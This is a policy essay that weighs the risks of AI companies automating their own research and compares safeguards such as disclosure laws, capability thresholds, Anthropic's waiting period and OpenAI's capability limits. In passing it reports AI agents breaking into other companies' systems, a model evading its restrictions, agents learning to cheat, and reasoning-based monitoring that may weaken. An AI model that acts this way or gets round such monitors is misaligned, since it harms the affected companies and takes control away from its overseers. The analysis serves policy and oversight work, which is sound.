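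Under the slow forecast, automation is likely to come later in the period. If 0.15 of the 0.2 falls in the third year, starting now prevents 1.6 × ¾ × ½ = 0.6 units. A safeguard that costs less than 0.6 units is worth starting under either forecast, even though the highest-stakes claim is true under only one of them. Fist and colleagues apply a similar test to their own proposals, which should be cheap, or useful for other reasons, even if automated AI research turns out to be unlikely.

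Partial automation is also a problem under the slow forecast, because some of the harm comes before any milestone is reached. Clark (2026), an Anthropic co-founder, describes a workshop on automated AI research in *Import AI 443*. Participants expected that human oversight would probably decline as AI did more of the research, and that faster progress would make it harder for anyone to notice a problem and step in. These were expectations, not measurements, but agents already produce more than people can easily review.

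In the calculation, that strain on review belongs in the floor, *F*. Raising *F* from 3 to 4 lowers the break-even probability from 7% to 6%, which puts the middle forecast above break-even, with an internal risk of 10.3. For the slow forecast to break even, *F* would have to rise to 8.4, almost three times its assumed value. Strained review therefore strengthens the case for better checks now, but a reader with slow forecasts would have to think today's internal harms are much worse than the known incidents suggest before accepting the highest-stakes claim.

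### Forecasts that move together

Multiplying the three probabilities gives the right answer only if each one is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. People tend to take each number from a separate debate instead, and the middle forecast above has this flaw. If the three events tend to occur together, the resulting product is too low.

There are good reasons to expect them to occur together. If automation comes earlier, software has more room left to improve, so the loop is more likely to sustain itself. A strong loop then quickly widens any gap between companies, because each month at ten times the old pace adds several months to a lead. Clark describes a similar link in oversight, where people contribute less as AI contributes more, and progress speeds up as a result.

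The effect can be large. Suppose the world is equally likely to be fast or slow. In every row below, the average probabilities are 0.45 for automation, 0.35 for the loop and 0.4 for the lead, as in the middle forecast.

| How the forecasts relate | Values in the fast world | Values in the slow world | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.45, 0.35, 0.4 | 0.45, 0.35, 0.4 | 6.3% |
| Mildly linked | 0.6, 0.45, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.25, 0.3 | 7.9% |
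| Strongly linked | 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 14.5% |
| Linked, but fast progress keeps companies close | 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 | 5.1% |

In the strongly linked case, the fast world contributes 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 28.8% and the slow one 0.2%, for an average of 14.5%. Even the mild link takes the middle forecast past the break-even point of 7%. A forecaster can avoid the mistake by estimating how likely the loop is in the worlds where automation happens. In the strongly linked case, nearly nine in ten of those are fast worlds, so the probability of the loop is 0.54 instead of 0.35.

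The last row is a reason for caution because the evidence so far suggests that several companies are speeding up together. Fast progress may keep them close if they hire from one another, buy the same chips and copy each other's ideas. It could also alarm companies and governments into slowing down before anyone gains a decisive lead, as Anthropic's pause in releases and its later start on the next training run partly illustrate. Automation is more firmly linked to the loop than either is to the lead, so the correlation probably raises the risk, but by less than the strongest case suggests.

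### Release risk rises with capability too

The calculation has so far kept *E* at 10 under every forecast, which favours the internal side. If AI research speeds up, the models that companies release also improve faster. This gives better tools to people who want to commit fraud, carry out cyberattacks or build weapons, and leaves defenders less time to adjust. The floor also rises, because a more capable agent can do more damage when it leaves its test environment.

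Suppose that, under the fast forecast, stronger models double both *E* and *F*, to 20 and 6. The break-even probability then doubles to 14%, which equals the probability of the whole chain, so internal use and release are equally risky, at 20 each. If stronger models tripled both, release would be riskier, at 30 against 23. A fast forecast therefore supports the highest-stakes claim only if the chain's share of the risk grows faster than the harm from ordinary use and misuse.

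How much *E* rises depends on whether companies release their strongest models. If they do, *E* rises by the full amount, but defenders also get better tools and no developer is far ahead of the public. If they keep the models in-house, *E* stays near its old level, but the internal lead grows, which probably makes a decisive lead more likely.

In the fast forecast with *E* at 20 and *F* at 6, the risks from release and internal use add up to 40 if companies release their best models. If they hold those models back, *E* might stay at 10, while the chance of a decisive lead might rise from 0.4 to 0.6. The chain then has a probability of 21%, internal risk is 27, and the total is 37. Internal use is now clearly riskier than release, although total risk is slightly lower. A company's caution with the public can therefore make the highest-stakes claim more true. If holding back raised the chance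 of a decisive lead to 0.7 instead, the total would be 40.5, and release would be marginally safer even before counting what customers gain from better models.

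## How safeguards are tied to forecasts and thresholds

Companies and lawmakers can write rules for internal AI use without agreeing on when AI will automate research. Some rules always apply, such as a duty to report a break-in. Others take effect only when a measurement crosses a threshold. A rule can also slow the feedback loop directly by requiring a delay before each new model is used to help build the next one.

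### Duties that always apply

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally. SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. It also requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. None of these duties depends on how much research AI does.

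In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for the Institute for Progress think tank, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out that neither law requires a company to disclose how far it has automated its research. Nor would either law have obliged OpenAI to disclose that its agents had broken into other companies' systems. Zvi sees another weakness, which is that a company can give the state one document and run itself by another. Anthropic, for example, wrote a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its own safety policy.

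The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to assess and reduce the most serious risks, including loss of control, throughout a model's life, including during development. However, the act mainly covers models that companies put on the market, and its preamble excludes most models that a company uses purely for its own processes. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI never meant to release, might therefore have fallen outside the act.

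Two bills in Congress would go further. According to Fist and colleagues, the FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and require them to say whether it involved internal use. That deadline would be a large change, since OpenAI took at least ten weeks to disclose that its long-running model had evaded its restrictions. The act would also require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require reports on internal models that show, unprompted, that they can substantially speed up or automate AI research.

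Companies have also adopted safeguards of their own. OpenAI now monitors whole sessions of its long-running internal agents instead of single actions. The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reports that OpenAI writes a "safety case", a structured argument that an activity is safe enough, before any large reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argues that the industry's older safety policies focused too much on releasing finished models and too little on building them.

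Monitoring may get harder as models improve. In Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says that the company partly relies on reading the reasoning that models write out, and that this may work less well once models do more of their computation without writing it down. An unchanged monitoring requirement can therefore protect people less over time.

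Outside evaluators are a partial remedy. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to giving a team of outsiders ongoing, employee-like access so they can check whether the company keeps its promises and examine both its training process and its finished models. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI made a similar commitment and, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*, announced in mid-November that it was bringing in teams from METR and Apollo Research. Zvi praises the commitments but thinks the companies are giving evaluators less than full employee access because they also want to protect trade secrets.

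### Thresholds for automated research

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) defines an "if-then commitment" as a company's commitment to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, delaying development or release if necessary. Karnofsky calls the capability that triggers the commitment a tripwire. People with opposite forecasts can accept the same commitment, since a sceptic expects it never to take effect. Fist and colleagues think that agreeing on concrete thresholds could therefore settle some of the disagreement over slowing down.

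Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for AI research. The table lists OpenAI's from its April 2025 Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's from its September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework.

| Company | Threshold | What follows | Latest finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one | Stronger protection against theft, and monitoring of all AI development inside the company | Not crossed in August 2026; crossed, according to its later stock market filing |
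| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | Stronger security | No crossing announced by early October 2026 |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | AI fully automates AI research, or a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | No further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards | No crossing announced by early October 2026 |
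| Google DeepMind, acceleration | The use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Stronger security, and a safety case before large-scale internal use | Not reached by Gemini 4 Argon |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Still stronger security, and a safety case | Not reached by Gemini 4 Argon |

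These thresholds are far apart. A company that improved its models 1.9 times as fast as before, as METR estimates for Anthropic, would arguably have passed Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold, but it would only be close to Anthropic's and far from the fivefold speed in OpenAI's upper threshold. OpenAI's lower threshold depends instead on how useful the model is to a researcher. That sounds close to the "automated research intern" that OpenAI announced in September, but the intern was a company goal, and reaching it is not a finding under the framework.

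Thresholds based on speed also detect a change late, because a company can tell that progress has sped up only after it has built several models at the new pace. By then, those models may already be working on their successors. Reporting adds to the delay. According to Zvi's account of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's current safety policy, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. If it crossed its threshold the day after a report, outsiders might not learn of this for six months. At twice the old pace, the company would by then have made as much progress as it used to make in a year.

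Karnofsky proposes the "limit eval" as an answer to slow or uninformative tests. It is the hardest test that a company could in principle run for a given danger, such as having a model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a chemical weapon. Limit evals are expensive, but they can serve as a backstop if capabilities suddenly jump. An equivalent for research might be to let a model run a complete project without help and have independent researchers judge the result.

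Companies also write these thresholds themselves and can change them. Zvi notes that Anthropic can revise its policy at any time, and calls it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He thinks its most important parts are the regular risk reports, a published plan for future safety work, and the power of senior executives, the board and a separate trust to block large advances in capability. Anthropic also now aims to protect its models against insiders, and recommends that the whole industry do the same, up to and including the chief executive. These protections would help against insider misuse however fast AI progresses.

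### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

In its August risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had crossed its threshold. Zvi reports that after METR published its assessment in November, Ajeya Cotra wrote that, based on her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy, the company had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. She had not seen the evidence that Anthropic removed.

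Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied on the day of publication that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research. He added that it was "hard to say exactly how much", ETV Bharat reports. He did not say whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, but the company later conceded that it had in the filing for its stock market listing, according to Rodriguez.

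The answer depends on whether the company's overall pace has to double or AI has to double it by itself. For the overall pace, METR's estimate of 1.9 is too close to 2 for the evidence to separate them. Rodriguez's wording suggests the stricter reading, that AI has to double the pace by itself, and METR's central figures fall short of that. In those figures, AI accounts for about 80% of the extra speed, which by itself makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. AI alone would double the pace only if the total acceleration reached 2.25, because 80% of the extra 1.25 is 1. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes 2.25, so Cotra could be right on the stricter reading too.

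When a result is this uncertain, treating the threshold as crossed too early is a smaller mistake than doing so too late. A company that acts too early tightens security and monitoring some months before it had to, and those measures are useful even when research is slow. If it acts too late, the models it is worried about have had months of access to its code and training runs under weaker controls. The choice would be less clear if crossing the threshold forced the company to stop work.

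Anthropic's threshold also requires some forecasting. The company plans to have its safeguards ready by the time it crosses the threshold, and some of them take months to build. A company that expects to cross in 2028 will start building them later than one that expects to cross in 2026. If it crosses earlier than it forecast, the safeguards may not be ready.

### A waiting period for new models

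A limit on the speed of the loop does not require a forecast of how fast it could run. Amodei's September essay gave reasons that support such a limit. He argued that calls to slow down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, but make sense now because today's models fail in ways worth studying. He worried that within six to 12 months a group of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet.

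On 30 November he went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed that Congress base a law on five principles:

- companies must assess the risks of their models;
- outsiders must test and audit them;
- independent evaluators must work inside the companies;
- a speed limit must prevent full recursive self-improvement;
- the law must pace the frontier of AI more generally.

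The first three are standing duties. The speed limit is a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. An expert agency could lengthen the period. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor and wants it to give people time to study a model before that model starts work on its successor.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. The Straits Times reports that the company may lengthen the period, and that Amodei thinks even a short wait is enough to keep a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

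#### What a wait does to the loop

The effect depends on the time between model generations. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, a February 2026 essay, puts the gap between new models at six to nine months before companies learned to train models that reason at length, and three to four months afterwards. Even on its cautious view of automated research, the gap could shrink to one or two months. Anthropic's three unreleased models finished training roughly one to two months apart, so a gap that short may already be realistic.

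If research on the next model stops during the wait, a generation that takes *G* days takes *G* + *W* days, where *W* is the waiting period. In practice, staff would carry on with the previous model. If the new model makes research *s* times as fast as the previous one does, then *W* days with the previous model achieve as much as *W*/*s* days with the new one, and the delay is only

*W* × (1 − 1/*s*)

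The table gives the length of a generation in days if research stops. The figures in brackets assume that the previous model carries on and that the new one would have made research 1.5 times as fast.

| Generation without a wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months (60 days) | 74 (65) | 120 (80) | 150 (90) |
| 3 months (90 days) | 104 (95) | 150 (110) | 180 (120) |
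| 6 months (180 days) | 194 (185) | 240 (200) | 270 (210) |

Anthropic's 14-day wait would slow a two-month loop by about a fifth at most, and a six-month loop by 7%. A 90-day wait could halve the speed of a three-month loop, or slow it by only a quarter if the previous model kept working during the wait. On a two-month loop, a 90-day wait would last through the whole next generation, so no model would help build its immediate successor.

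A wait matters most if research keeps speeding up. In Eth and Davidson's example of an accelerating loop, each doubling of software efficiency takes three quarters as long as the last, and ten doublings take about seven and a half months. If each doubling needed a new model and research stopped during every wait, ten doublings would take about 12 months with a 14-day wait, 27 with a 60-day wait and 37 with a 90-day wait. However fast research became, a company could complete no more than about six generations a year with a 60-day wait, or 26 with a 14-day wait.

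That ceiling is weaker if older models keep working, because they can build several new models while the first is still waiting. Progress could speed up, but each new model would still have to be at least 60 days old before it could help build others.

The formula also shows why a sceptic might accept the proposal. If a new model hardly helps research, *s* is close to 1 and the wait causes almost no delay. A 90-day wait delays the next generation by about four days at *s* = 1.05, compared with 81 days at *s* = 10.

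Companies could exploit the definitions that a waiting period depends on. Amodei's legal proposal applies the waiting period to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer could divide one large improvement into several that are each too small to count. Exempting safety research creates a similar problem, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is safety research but also makes the model a better research assistant. Evaluators inside the company would have to check how these definitions are applied, so the waiting period would work only if the standing duties were also in place.

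#### Too short, or too much power for too few

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who warns about catastrophic risks from AI, argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that the 14-day wait is absurdly short. He assumes that six more generations would be enough for Anthropic to lose control of its models and, generously, that the company makes no progress during each wait. The waits then add up to 6 × 14 = 84 days, less than three months.

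Amodei's own standard supports this criticism. He wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time well. Over six generations, the legal version's wait of 60 to 90 days adds up to about one to one and a half years, while Anthropic's 14 days add up to less than a quarter of a year. If older models keep working during the wait and new ones are 1.5 times as fast, the time gained falls to a third of that, or four to six months for the legal version and four weeks for Anthropic's. The agency would then have to raise the wait to about six months per generation to meet Amodei's standard.

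Häggström also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any delay it can get, and he wants Anthropic to stop on its own and explain why. Amodei considers stopping infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

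Zvi finds this answer incomplete. The worry about authoritarian states applies only if American companies pause alone, so it leaves open whether Amodei would want a pause that included everyone. Zvi also thinks Amodei doesn't explain why he is confident that companies can build AI safely, or how he would notice if he were wrong.

Not all of Anthropic's rivals have shown the same restraint. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and one of its executives had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. A rival without a waiting period gains on Anthropic with each generation of models, and it gains more when each new model helps more with AI research. This is the best argument for making the wait a legal duty, and it also explains why Anthropic's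 voluntary wait is so short.

Other critics think such a law would do too much. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, fears that companies that can afford large legal teams would write the rules and shut out everyone else. He also complains that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but says nothing about how to align the officials who could switch it off. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that, under Amodei's proposal, public agencies or licensed outsiders could block a model's training or release.

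The concern about incumbents applies to some parts of the proposal more than others. A waiting period applies to the companies with the strongest models, so a start-up that builds products on someone else's model would never have to observe it. It would even help followers catch up, because the leader would have to wait and a company with weaker models might not. Risk assessments, audits and resident evaluators, however, cost a similar amount whatever the company's size, so they would burden a small developer trying to reach the frontier far more than Anthropic.

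Le Pogam's point about officials is harder to answer. An agency that can extend a waiting period can hold back one company and spare another, and the order that briefly took Anthropic's Fable model offline in June shows how loosely a government may define its reasons. Fixed limits on the wait would reduce that danger, but they would also remove the flexibility the agency would need if the loop turned out much faster than expected.

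### OpenAI's proposal to limit capability

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published one called *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how smart AI may become relative to people, however fast it gets there. According to the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), the limits could rise as people become more confident in safety techniques, and a developer would have to show that it has adequate safeguards before its models pass each capability threshold.

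They argue that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it were too far beyond human understanding, which differs from the usual worry about misaligned AI. In the post accompanying the essay, quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman calls how much smarter than people AI should become "a very deep question" for society. He expects that alignment and people's ability to monitor the models will limit progress in the near term. The first threshold would therefore depend mainly on monitoring.

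OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests, to set the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means the model's uncertainty is, on average, equal to that of a choice among eight equally likely words. OpenAI has promised to publish its own figures over time.

A company can calculate perplexity as soon as a model finishes training and, unlike measures of research speed, it needs no earlier period for comparison. But Diario TI reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculates its figures with internal code, so outsiders can't check them. Two models could have the same perplexity even if one, after further training, is a far better research agent.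 A threshold based on perplexity alone would miss that difference, and further training of that kind also taught OpenAI's agents to cheat.

The essay does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. OpenAI wants developers to agree on shared standards, whereas Amodei wants a law, though he welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure of capability. An industry standard could come into force sooner, but companies that believe a rival is about to pull ahead have a strong reason to leave it. OpenAI raises this problem itself, saying it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, OpenAI wants common standards so that careful companies do not lose out.

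The two proposals would suit different kinds of fast progress. A waiting period slows a loop that runs through many small generations, but does nothing about a single very large jump. A capability limit would catch the large jump if someone measured it correctly, but would let a company run through small generations at any speed until it reached the limit.

### Measures worth having under any forecast

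In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to "pace" automated AI research. Fist and colleagues found the request too vague to act on and proposed a conditional version. The government would first set thresholds by specifying which research activities pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move people and computing power to safety research or to making existing AI more widely useful. They stress that AI could still improve much faster under this kind of pacing than it does today.

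They set five tests for measures to take now. A measure should concern only harms that are serious and irreversible. It should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. It should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks turn out to be unlikely. It should not put careful companies and countries at a disadvantage, and it should not create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

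The third test matters most to people who disagree about forecasts. Better defences against cyberattacks pass it easily, since hackers are a problem at any speed of progress. A larger budget for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, also passes easily. Fist and colleagues would give the center at least $84 million a year. They also want the government to develop technology for verifying how computing power is used. This would help enforce a future agreement with China but would be less useful if no such agreement is needed, so they propose prototypes and prizes instead of a full system.

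They want companies to publish much more about automated research, including how far internal models are ahead of public ones, how often people review AI's work and how companies divide computing power between tasks. But they would leave most of this voluntary and require disclosure only for risk management, incidents and the documents that describe how a company wants its models to behave. This weakens their plan, because a threshold for AI research can't work without figures on how fast the research is going, and Anthropic removed most of that evidence from METR's report for commercial reasons. The companies that do publish voluntarily are also unlikely to be the ones that outsiders most need to hear from.

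The waiting period is not among their 23 recommendations, but it does fairly well on the same tests. A developer loses little by waiting if new models barely speed up research, and customers can still use the models in the meantime. The waiting period fails the fourth test when only one company adopts it, and it might fail the fifth if an agency could extend it at will.

In their RAND paper, Sarma and colleagues look for policies that would perform well on a range of plausible paths for AI progress. This standard is stricter than requiring a policy to be cheap if progress is slow. A yearly survey of AI companies would cost almost nothing if progress were slow, but if a company doubled its pace every few months, the results would be useless before anyone read them. Reports every month, or whenever a new model finishes training, would be useful in both cases.

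They also identify that such reports would need to include how much research AI does, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, and how much of each model's improvement comes from AI's own ideas. Neither AI developers nor the leading chip companies systematically report these figures. The last would be the most informative about the loop, but also the hardest to measure because researchers and agents now develop many ideas together.

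In February, Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, accepted that the uncertainty itself was the most important fact for policymakers. He still opposed safety standards for frontier models because he doubted that officials could design good ones. His objection is strongest against detailed technical rules, such as a fixed list of tests that models may outgrow within months. It is much weaker against incident reports, whistleblower protections, and evaluators inside the companies, which would teach officials what they need to know to write better rules later.
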